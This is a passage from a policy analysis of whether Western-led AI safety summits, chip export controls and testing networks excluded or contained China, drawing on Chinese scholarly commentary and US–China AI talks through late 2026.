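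The passage on AI safety institutes is a more plausible reason for China not to have signed. Ministers affirmed the "unique role" of these institutes in international cooperation, and China did not have one until its counterpart, CnAISDA, appeared about nine months later. Most of the countries that signed had no institute either, and the ministers allowed for "other relevant institutions". But the leaders had announced the day before that they wanted to link their institutes in a network of "key partners", and Chinese officials might reasonably have wondered whether they were endorsing a network that would exclude them.

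Chinese critics would probably prefer the explanation that other governments had settled the substance before China arrived. It has some support, because the ministers wrote that they were building on the three priorities discussed on the first day of the summit, and China was not there that day. The British and South Korean governments also co-hosted both sessions. In Paris, by contrast, the hosts drew on a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. If China had a seat on that committee, this could help explain why it was willing to sign in Paris.

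Like China, 17 of the 27 countries that signed the Ministerial Statement had not been at the leaders' session. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya all accepted priorities that others had discussed without them. Given its ambitions in AI, China may well have minded this more than they did, particularly if it suspected the others of meeting to agree a position against it. But that would make Seoul a case of China refusing terms it had not helped to set, rather than of Western governments shutting it out.

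The best guess is that China declined to sign out of both discomfort about joint thresholds and resentment at the leaders' closed session, with low confidence in how much each mattered. Either way, the ministers' session counts against the exclusion version of the charge, because the hosts let China in and China chose not to sign. It fits the rule-writing version better, though it also shows the limits of the power to write rules, since China could decline the text without visible consequences. Britain responded that it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work", and nine months later Britain itself left the Paris summit without signing.

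## Where inclusion stopped: testing networks, chips and bilateral talks

No summit text affects how fast Chinese companies can build AI. American officials decide which chips those companies may buy, and a small group of institutes decides how to test new models and with whom. If Western governments wanted to include China generally, chip controls and model testing should show some sign of it too. The comparison is imperfect, because Britain issued the Bletchley invitation but the United States controls the chips.

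| Case | Who decided | What happened to China | Version of the charge it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | US government | Lost free access to the best American chips | Technology denial |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The member governments, led at first by the US | Not a member | Exclusion and rule-writing |
| CnAISDA | Chinese institutions, with government support | Gained a body to represent it abroad, but no known place in the network's joint tests | Exclusion |
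| International AI Safety Report | UK government and the report's chair | Chinese scientists advised on it and helped write it | Exclusion and rule-writing (counts against both) |
| US–China talks on AI | Both governments | Took part as one of two parties | Exclusion (counts against it) |

### The chip rules and the date of the summit

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for selling China the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it was very fast at calculating and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips that exchanged data below that rate but calculated about as fast. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, which brought both chips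 under the controls.

The day after the new rule, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it objected to obstructing other countries' AI development. The Bletchley summit opened two weeks later.

The timing is weak evidence that the 2023 rule was linked to the summit. The original controls came eight months before Sunak announced the summit, and the 2023 rule closed a gap that Nvidia's new chips had exposed. Washington would have had the same reason to close it without the summit. President Biden was also due to meet Xi Jinping in mid-November, so a rule issued at almost any time that autumn would have come shortly before a meeting with Chinese officials.

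Beijing evidently did not think the rule was a reason to stay away. Nine days after the department issued it, Dowden announced that China had accepted the invitation.

But the same people ran both policies. Gina Raimondo, who shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley, headed the department that wrote the chip rules. Her department also housed the American AI safety institute announced at the summit. She presumably saw no contradiction in this, as one would expect if Washington had deliberately chosen to talk to China about AI while restricting its access to chips.

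### Where the controls stand in late 2026

The overlap was closer in November 2026, when the Trump administration issued a new chip rule on 16 November as Trump began a trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that he often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and the two presidents met that day.

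Even so, Trump may not have chosen the date to pressure Xi. The Commerce Department was already under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes a scandal the week before involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips.

The new rule deals with rented computing power. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy American chips legally and let Chinese developers use them over the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence if the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance, a measure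 of how much calculation a chip can do).

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at 16,000 units per chip. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported training its December 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, so the limit is just over a third of what that model used. It therefore affects developers well below today's frontier.

The rule does not require this licence for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It requires one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export limits from the last days of the Biden administration, which nobody had enforced.

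China can still buy some good American chips. The most advanced Nvidia processor available to Chinese buyers under licence is the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it as China tried to build its own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind.

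The charge that the United States is trying to contain China by denying it technology is therefore largely accurate as a description of the policy. American officials say openly that they want to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to train their best models. Critics and defenders disagree about the motive. Selling the H200 chip to China fits badly with a plan to stop Chinese AI altogether, but it is consistent with wanting to keep China some distance behind.

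### A testing network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the statement of intent that the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

Kenya was the testing network's only member from outside the group of like-minded countries at Bletchley. Its membership shows that a country did not need a powerful AI industry to join. It is weaker evidence against the complaint about a small circle, since the United States had made Kenya a "major non-NATO ally" that June.

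Countries evidently did not need an AI safety institute to join. France was a founding member but announced its own institute only in January 2025, two months after the meeting. The members must therefore have had some reason for leaving China out other than its lack of an institute.

Gao Longxu's CISS briefing, published before the meeting, was less favourable than its opening suggests. Gao expected the meeting to coordinate safety policy and lower companies' costs of complying with different national rules. But he also predicted that it would divide the world into rival camps (阵营化), with G7 countries at the centre of a fairly exclusive technology network. Members of a "core circle" would share technology among themselves, while countries in an "outer circle" would face stricter checks before receiving it. Western safety standards would then become a technical barrier to everyone else.

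Gao's argument combines all three versions of the charge. He did not name China, but he almost certainly had it in mind. His evidence for the barrier is weak. To support the claim that grading AI systems by risk would burden non-Western developers, he cites an article about EU regulation, which is a different policy from the network's.

He also predicted "governance involution" (治理内卷), meaning that governments would compete to hold summits and publish declarations with little practical effect. This is hard to reconcile with his first prediction, because a network that produced mostly symbolic statements could still have insulted the countries it left out but could hardly have kept them from using technology.

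The members' first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download, on subjects such as general knowledge and performance in several languages. A government worried about espionage would have had little reason to exclude Chinese researchers from that exercise. It would have had a much better reason to exclude them from tests of whether unreleased models could help with biological weapons, and the members may have wanted to keep membership small with such work in mind.

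Later events count against seeing the network as an instrument of American containment. The United States was its first chair and had promised it $11 million. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that $3.8 million of this was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled. The American institute's founding director resigned shortly after Trump took office, and the Commerce Department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American government would probably have looked after the network better if it had valued it as a way to hold China back.

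In December 2025 the testing network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. It still had the same ten members, which did not include China.

### Why China built a network of its own

Chinese experts had wanted an AI safety institute since at least June 2024, when several welcomed the idea at a conference in Beijing. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutions, and websites appeared claiming to represent China's AI safety institute. CnAISDA, launched at an official side event of the Paris summit in February 2025, brought many of the leading institutions together under one name.

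Singer and colleagues think this arrangement spared the government from choosing a winner. It also let China take part in talks abroad without placing new safety requirements on its own developers. The structure was not unique to China, since Canada, France and India had already spread the job across several existing bodies.

CnAISDA has little capacity of its own. When Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no separate staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), do test models, though the quality of their tests is sometimes unclear.

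In its founding document, the association asks that the UN be the main forum for AI governance and that AI safety institutes around the world exchange good practice. In the English version, it also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could be catastrophic for humanity. In the Chinese version, it calls for early warnings about such systems and scientific agreement on red lines, but does not mention thresholds. Nine months after China declined in Seoul to sign the ministers' statement on thresholds, a body with its government's support was using nearly the same language to foreign readers. Like Zhipu's promise in Seoul, this suggests that China had not objected to the idea itself.

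Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who presented CnAISDA in Paris, also leads CISS, the Tsinghua centre that had published Gao's warning about rival camps three months earlier. So people at the centre could suspect the network of being a closed Western club and still want China to work with its members.

Belonging to the network did not stop Singapore or Britain from dealing with Chinese researchers separately. Singapore had worked with BAAI on "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and Britain's institute had contacted Chinese organisations.

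The United States was much less open. It put BAAI on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it with American technology, and members of Congress proposed restricting AI research with China. Singer and colleagues expected CnAISDA to struggle to find foreign institutes willing to test models with it. There is no public record of a joint test between CnAISDA and the network.

Western reluctance is probably only part of the reason. China chose CnAISDA to represent it abroad but left testing to the member institutions, so an institute that wanted to test a model would have had to deal with one of them. BAAI is among the most capable members, but the Entity List makes it harder for American partners to work with it. Even if Washington's concern was security, its restrictions had the effect of exclusion that Gao had predicted.

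### Chinese scientists on the safety report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The British government commissioned it after Bletchley and chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI scientist, to chair it. Singer and colleagues record that three prominent Chinese scientists helped oversee the 2025 edition. They included Zeng Yi, a member of its expert panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

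This is better evidence of inclusion than a seat at a plenary, because the report shapes how governments discuss AI risks. A host trying to monopolise discourse power would have had good reason to keep Chinese scientists out of the report. But their role was mostly advisory, and their names also gave a British project more authority in China.

The report drew largely on published research, so Britain could include them without sharing secrets. They also did not have to accept Bengio's opinions. Fu disputed his warnings about open-source AI around the time of the Paris summit, arguing that openness makes problems easier to detect even if it also makes misuse easier.

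### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks when they met in November 2023. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their country's AI sector. The two sides announced no agreement and held no second round while Biden was president.

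China was willing to discuss AI risks with the United States, even though it accused the US government of obstructing its AI development. It also insisted on including chips in the discussion, while American officials preferred to keep them separate.

In September 2026 China and the United States held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ["The China–US AI dialogue begins"], 2026). Xi and Trump met in Washington later that month and agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

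The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the two countries would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China did not adopt the name, though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. A ministry spokesman instead called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and added that the UN should still have the central role in governing AI. China agreed to this two-country dialogue even though it often criticises rules made in small groups.

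The agenda is more specific than most summit texts. Bessent said future discussions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Ministers in Seoul had expressed concern about much the same dangers in a statement that China did not sign. China was nevertheless willing to discuss them directly with Washington, in talks whose agenda it could help set from the start.

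On 10 November Bessent went further, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China did not join the agreement on pre-release testing at Bletchley. If the exchange takes place, it will count against the claim that Western governments always exclude China from technical work. But exchanging advice on how to test is a much smaller step than testing models together or sharing the results.

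The same day, US secretary of state Marco Rubio was more cautious, telling reporters that there had been conversations at a technical level but that "we don't have anything to announce" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

The incident channel will also need a lot of preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which were serious enough to share. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

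Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua reported Xi's more general remark that AI should stay under human control. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but admitted that they "didn't go into definitions" (translated from the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, 2026). The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

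These talks are strong evidence against the claim that the United States wants to keep China out of every serious discussion of AI. They reveal much less about whether it wants to deny China technology. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent told the same television interviewer about both the agreement on military AI and continued limits on chip sales. His department was involved in both policies, since the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November chip rule.

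### Can a government withhold chips and still want shared rules?

American officials could reply that they are sincere in pursuing both chip controls and shared safety rules. A government may fear both that China will use advanced AI for weapons or cyber attacks and that an accident in a Chinese laboratory will harm Americans. Chip controls respond to the first fear and shared safety rules to the second. A government can refuse to give a rival powerful hardware and still want it to safely use the hardware it already has.

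The same reasoning applies to test data. A government may keep its own test results secret to guard against espionage and still sincerely want China to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

This reply works well against the claim that restrictions prove safety talk is a pretext. It is less convincing when American officials give reasons that have little to do with security. Trump has said he is reluctant to add new safeguards because he wants to preserve America's lead, and VOA reports that he does not want to share that lead with China. Security and economic advantage are hard to separate here because the same chips serve both, but Chinese critics use "containment" to mean roughly this wish to stay ahead.

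A better test is whether Washington would accept a safety rule that reduced its lead. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company could train a model beyond a set level of capability until it had passed certain tests. If American companies were ahead, they would reach the limit first, and Chinese companies could catch up while the American companies waited. A government that cared only about staying ahead would avoid such a rule. An agreement to stop all new training on a fixed date would instead preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect it.

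The measures that the two governments have agreed or discussed since September would not slow either country down much. Warning each other about incidents and exchanging advice on testing could make both safer with little disadvantage to the country that is ahead. An American government that sincerely wants to avoid accidents would likely support these measures, but so would one that will cooperate only as long as it stays ahead.

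## How Chinese commentary and policy developed after Bletchley

Chinese scholars wrote about the summits with somewhat less suspicion after Bletchley, as one would expect if the invitation had reassured them. Two accounts of global AI governance from late 2024 and early 2025 treat the Bletchley Declaration as a step forward, and the later texts discussed here don't repeat the charge that Britain held the summit to seize control of the rules. But most of these texts still contain complaints about technology blockades or closed groups, sometimes within a page or two of their praise for Bletchley.

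The evidence is six texts by Chinese authors, published between November 2024 and July 2026. They are a convenience sample, not the result of a systematic search of Chinese journals and newspapers, and they weren't chosen to balance friendly and hostile views, so they can't show how common an opinion is in China. They also can't show that anyone changed their mind, because none of the critics quoted in the newspapers in 2023 wrote any of them.

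The six texts are not fully independent of one another. Fudan University and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, both contributed to the first. A CICIR scholar wrote one of the later texts for a journal run by a Fudan centre, and that centre's secretary general led the work on another.

Most of the six are surveys of global AI governance or policy essays, so one would also expect a calmer tone than in the newspapers of 2023.

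### Two surveys that name Bletchley

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, which the academy launched with 14 other Chinese institutions in November 2024, gives Bletchley two sentences. It says Britain saw AI as an opportunity to increase its global influence, and credits Britain with holding the first summit and securing "the first international declaration on AI security".

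The report therefore presents Bletchley as both an achievement and a bid for influence. The second description is much milder than the accusation by Lu and colleagues a year earlier that Britain was trying to monopolise the rules. The report attributes similar motives to the United States and the EU, but not to China. It says that Washington controlled chip exports to keep its lead and that the EU passed its AI law to lead global governance.

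They also put the summit in a section on individual countries' practices rather than the one on multilateral platforms, which covers the UN, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. Someone who knew of Bletchley only from this passage would not know that China attended the summit or signed its declaration.

The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its partners made harsher comments, objecting to "some countries" that built exclusive blocs and tried to lead by blocking other countries' AI development. They did not connect either complaint to the summit.

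Han Yonghui and two colleagues at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies were more positive about Bletchley, but also blunter about the West. Their paper, *人工智能全球治理的现状、困境和中国路径* ("Global AI governance: current state, difficulties and China's path"), published online in January 2025, used the summit as its example of countries starting to build a framework for cooperation (Han, Zhou and Xu, 2025). They noted that 28 countries, including China and the United States, had signed the declaration, and said this marked an "initial consensus" (初步共识) on AI governance.

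Later in the same paragraph, the article says that the United States and the West feared China's rise in AI and were pressing their own companies to restrict China's access to advanced AI and semiconductors. The next part uses the word "contain" (遏制) to describe what Western countries, led by the United States, were doing to China's high-tech development.

This is consistent, since the summit had little to do with chips. The article is roughly what one would expect from scholars who had dropped the charge that China was being excluded, if they ever held it, but still believed it was being denied technology.

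Han and colleagues also accused the United States and the EU of trying to dominate global AI rules and turn them into weapons. But their examples were export restrictions, laws against exchanges of AI talent and obstacles to cooperation, none of which came from the summits. They recommended that China hold more talks with developed countries on AI safety and ethics and learn from those countries' "advanced" approaches to governance, which suggests they did not see Western safety policy as only a pretext.

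### Bletchley drops out of the story

In August 2025 Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University published a short bilingual article, *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* ("China's vision for global AI governance"). Wang and Zhang (2025) did not mention any of the summits. They credited the UN and its agencies with recent progress in building institutions, and said that Europe, the United States, China and South-East Asia had each developed relatively mature regulatory systems. Their strongest criticism was that "some countries" treated superiority in AI as a tool of geopolitical competition.

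In June 2026, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for science, technology and cyber security, discussed the summits in the first issue of a journal from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). Li Yan did not name Bletchley but wrote that Britain, South Korea, France and India had held summits to build new international platforms for governing AI. The next sentence is about China's own World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held annually in Shanghai, which Li Yan evidently regarded as the same kind of event.

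Li Yan argued that the summits had achieved too little, exposing large differences between countries and mostly producing voluntary guidelines and declarations. Gao Longxu had predicted something similar in the CISS briefing of November 2024, but had also warned about rival camps. Li Yan wrote that governance had become divided into camps, but blamed competition between major powers in general, not the hosts of the summits.

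The last text, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), is a report of about 80 pages that a Fudan team led by Yao Xu prepared for the Shanghai conference in July 2026. It mentions the summits in Paris and New Delhi but not Bletchley. The team criticised the United States much more harshly than Li Yan had, describing a move towards "alliance-based containment", by which they meant chip controls and American efforts to remove China from allied supply chains and research.

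| Text | Date | How Bletchley appears | Main complaint about other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and 14 others | November 2024 | Both: a first international declaration, and part of Britain's pursuit of influence | Exclusive blocs and technology blockades by "some countries" |
| Han and colleagues | January 2025 | Cooperation: an "initial consensus" | Western containment of China's high-tech industry |
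| Wang and Zhang | August 2025 | Not at all | "Some countries" use AI as a geopolitical tool |
| Li Yan | June 2026 | Not by name; the British summit is one of several new platforms | Rivalry between major powers |
| Yao and team | July 2026 | Not at all | American containment through chips and alliances |

The silence may not mean much, because Wang and Zhang had little space and were writing about the previous month's Shanghai conference. By 2026 the UN had also set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, which gave Chinese authors more recent events than Bletchley to write about and a forum their government preferred.

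The Fudan team's omission of Bletchley is more informative because they had plenty of room to mention it. They listed the main frameworks that rich countries had led while developing countries merely accepted the rules, including the EU's AI law, an American executive order and the G7's Hiroshima process. If they considered Bletchley a leading case of Western rule-writing, this list was the obvious place to include it. They may have become less critical of the summit, or left it out because it produced no rules worth criticising.

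### A complaint on behalf of other countries

In 2023 Chinese critics mostly complained that Britain was keeping China out of the important sessions. In these later texts, the complaint is usually that the developing world is excluded. Han and colleagues cited a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The seven G7 members had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. The Fudan team wrote of a "representation deficit", and Li Yan wrote that rules favoured the interests of a few.

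The absence of the 118 countries is a stronger complaint than the one about Wu Zhaohui's seat, because Britain could answer the complaint about the seat by inviting China, but those countries would still be missing. It also rests partly on numbers that anyone can check, whereas the charge of containment depends on motives.

The change could mean that the complaint about China's own exclusion had lost some of its force after China attended several summits. But China has other reasons to speak for developing countries, since it wants their support at the UN and sells technology to many of them. Wu had also already asked at Bletchley for developing countries to have more of a voice. The change is therefore weak evidence that suspicion had eased.

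### Paris, where Washington was the obstacle

The Paris summit of February 2025 was a good test of how Chinese commentators saw the series, because the United States and Britain were the ones that refused to sign the final statement. Commentators who believed the summits belonged to a Western club could have said that its leading members left as soon as they lost control of the text, while those who thought only Washington was the problem could have praised the summit and blamed the Americans.

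The available responses are closer to the second. China Daily's analysts cited the American refusal to sign to promote China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. Fu Ying, the head of CISS, also blamed the United States, but for its technology policy rather than its refusal to sign.

Fu Ying spoke on 10 February at a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank. Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) records her remarks in Chinese and English. She twice cited Bletchley in China's favour. When someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, she said it had set up an equivalent network, had taken part in Bletchley and was following the work of other countries' institutes. When asked about the risks of AI, she mentioned that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

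She criticized Washington, saying that years of American efforts to block China's technology had poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. The wording is slightly stronger in the Chinese version, which has "blockade and suppression" (封锁和打压). She did not mention the closed sessions at Bletchley or the network of institutes that China was not in.

Fu also argued for treating those restrictions as a safety problem. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in 2019 that people could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together with other countries. The machines were more likely to win, she said, if countries shut each other out or used AI against each other. She therefore called geopolitical interference a third level of concern in AI safety, alongside risks from how people use AI and risks from the technology itself.

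The English version opens with the statement that AI safety governance should "transcend geopolitical interference". The Chinese version has no such sentence, so it was apparently meant for foreign readers. The statement is also less neutral than it sounds, because the interference she described was mostly American, and transcending it would mean fewer restrictions on China.

Fu's argument is weakest in assuming that restrictions on technology prevent cooperation on safety. China and the United States have since resumed talks on AI while the chip controls remained in place. Fu could reply that resentment over chips makes such talks less substantive, which is plausible but hard to measure. American officials could also argue that slowing the development of powerful models in China makes a dangerous accident there less likely.

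Her remarks do not judge the American and British refusal to sign. She made at least some of them before the summit ended, and the record that Tsinghua CISS posted on 15 February does not mention the refusal. Neither she nor China Daily's analysts called the summit series inclusive. At most, their comments suggest that they found it useful and saw Washington as the obstacle, without accusing the hosts. Two responses are too few to show how Chinese commentators generally reacted.

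### From too much talk of safety to too little

The Fudan team instead complained that Western countries had gradually given less weight to AI safety in their international policy. They cited the Paris and New Delhi summits, where the focus had shifted to development and investment, and noted that Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes.

Blaming the West for this is a little unfair, since India hosted one of the two summits and China had itself asked for more attention to development. Still, Yao's team accused Western governments of neglecting safety, whereas the original charge was that those governments used safety to hold China back.

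The two complaints are hard to reconcile. The same report cites Stanford University's AI index, which shows that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by a wide margin in 2023 but by only 2.7% in March 2026. If international safety rules had been mainly a tool for holding China back, Washington and London should have wanted them more as China caught up, but they lost interest instead.

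Someone who believed that AI safety was a pretext for containing China could answer that Washington had decided chip controls worked better, or that it feared safety rules would slow American companies as much as Chinese ones. Both answers are reasonable, but they turn the charge into one about chips.

### China's own venues

While attending the summits, China also built forums where it could set the agenda. It has launched several proposals at its annual conference in Shanghai, including a declaration on AI governance in July 2024. That month the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, supported by more than 140 countries, on helping countries develop their AI capabilities. China then proposed a "group of friends" at the UN to work on the same subject.

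At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Wang and Zhang presented it as a way to deepen innovation, spread the benefits of AI and strengthen joint governance. The Fudan team described it as a platform for cooperation, especially with developing countries. In July 2026, governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Fudan report, dated the same month, still describes the organisation as a proposal, presumably because the team finished writing before the signing.

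A permanent international organisation requires more commitment than a summit, so this is China's most serious step so far towards a venue of its own. It could mean China had given up on the Western summits, or simply that it wanted the status of hosting an organisation.

The timing suggests that China promoted its own venues out of ambition more than disappointment with Bletchley. The World Internet Conference, another Chinese-led event, became an international organisation based in Beijing in July 2022, more than a year before the summit. In its October 2023 initiative, two weeks before Wu spoke at Bletchley, China also called for a new UN body to govern AI. It was therefore building or proposing venues before it could know how Britain would treat it. But Chinese distrust of Western rule-making also predates Bletchley, so the timing doesn't rule out distrust as a motive.

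China's attendance also suggests that it did not want to replace the summits. It sent a more senior delegate to Paris than to Bletchley, and it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A government that wanted to replace the summits would probably have sent more junior people or stayed away, to avoid lending them authority. The evidence is moderate at best, since attending takes little effort and an absent government gives up its chance to object.

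China's venues also deal largely with different subjects from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, where governments concentrated on severe risks from the most capable models. The programmes that Yao's team described mostly concern computing power, training and access to open models. For example, 38 people from 21 countries attended a workshop on AI and its governance in Shanghai in October 2025. The team also listed the overseas business of Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies as part of China's contribution to "international public goods". Ordinary commercial and diplomatic ambition explains that list quite well.

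Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote a joint AI safety network, which is closer to what the Western institutes do. It would assess algorithms, give early warning of risks from models, and respond to emergencies. A country left out of one testing network might well start another. But the two networks are not entirely separate, because Singapore belongs both to ASEAN and to the network that excludes China.

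The best evidence for distrust is the Fudan team's own explanation that China had promoted AI governance at the UN partly in response to the effects of "small-group mechanisms". The team also advised China not to make its partners cut ties with other countries' technology, evidently with American policy in mind. This evidence is not conclusive, because an ambitious government would say much the same to win over developing countries.

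Ambition and distrust probably both played a part, with ambition explaining more. Britain also hoped to gain influence by hosting Bletchley, and few people would take that as a sign that it distrusted the UN. The distrust in these texts is mostly about chips and closed groups. No author argued that China needed its own organisation because of how Britain had treated it at Bletchley.

If few Western governments join the new organisation, China may have wanted to exclude them, or they may have declined to take part. It would be more useful to know whether China invited them, and whether it had settled the founding text before it did so. The same questions apply to the hosts of the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

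### Small circles and core circles

Li Yan's proposals are the best sign of reduced suspicion. They call for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, using documents such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit. A model would cross a red line if there were a credible way for it to cause mass deaths, make society collapse, paralyze critical infrastructure or threaten human existence. Its developers would then have to stop work on it and let a third party verify the danger.

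Li Yan's proposal for binding rules goes further than the ministerial statement China declined to sign in Seoul. Li Yan was not speaking for the government and did not specify who the third party would be. Even so, a scholar who saw the summits as a way to contain China would be unlikely to base such a proposal on one of their texts.

Li Yan also recommended a "core governance circle" of countries that already largely agreed. They would begin by sharing information, aligning standards and testing models jointly, and other countries would join later. This closely resembles what Britain did with like-minded countries. In the CISS briefing, Gao had used almost the same phrase, "core circle", for what he feared the Western testing network would become.

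The Fudan team likewise wanted to build up a "core governance circle" through pilot projects, and in the same report condemned governance "small circles". They could say that their circle would be open to newcomers, but the countries that agreed to the Bletchley testing plan also said they would look to work with others. These scholars seem to accept small groups as a method and to object mainly to groups that leave China out.

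China's inclusion in the summits evidently did not persuade some scholars to drop the charge of containment. The clearest evidence is that Yao's team were still writing about containment and small circles in July 2026, after all four summits. Han and colleagues are almost as strong an example, since in early 2025 they praised Bletchley but still thought the West was containing China.

### Published words and private beliefs

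Because of censorship, some phrases are weak evidence of what a Chinese author thinks. In November 2024 the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and its partners opposed "exclusive organizations that maliciously obstruct technological development in other countries", wording very close to that of the government's 2023 initiative. An author might repeat it out of conviction, habit or prudence.

Passages that go beyond the official formulas are more informative. Han and colleagues recommended learning from Western governance, and Li Yan recommended third-party verification, though neither recommendation was required. The Fudan report's detailed account of American policy also looks like the team's own judgement, since a brief mention of exclusive groups would have satisfied censors.

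Polite statements are as hard to interpret as hostile ones. Fu was speaking to foreigners in Paris and had reason to mention that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, because it made China look responsible. She could have valued the signature for that reason and still distrusted the British government that had asked for it. Singer's report that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley is hard to interpret for the same reason.

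Officials may also have changed their minds without saying so in print. A diplomat who came back from Bletchley reassured would gain little by publicly contradicting a charge his government still found useful in arguing against chip controls. Another might have felt insulted by the closed sessions but kept quiet to protect his access to the next summit.
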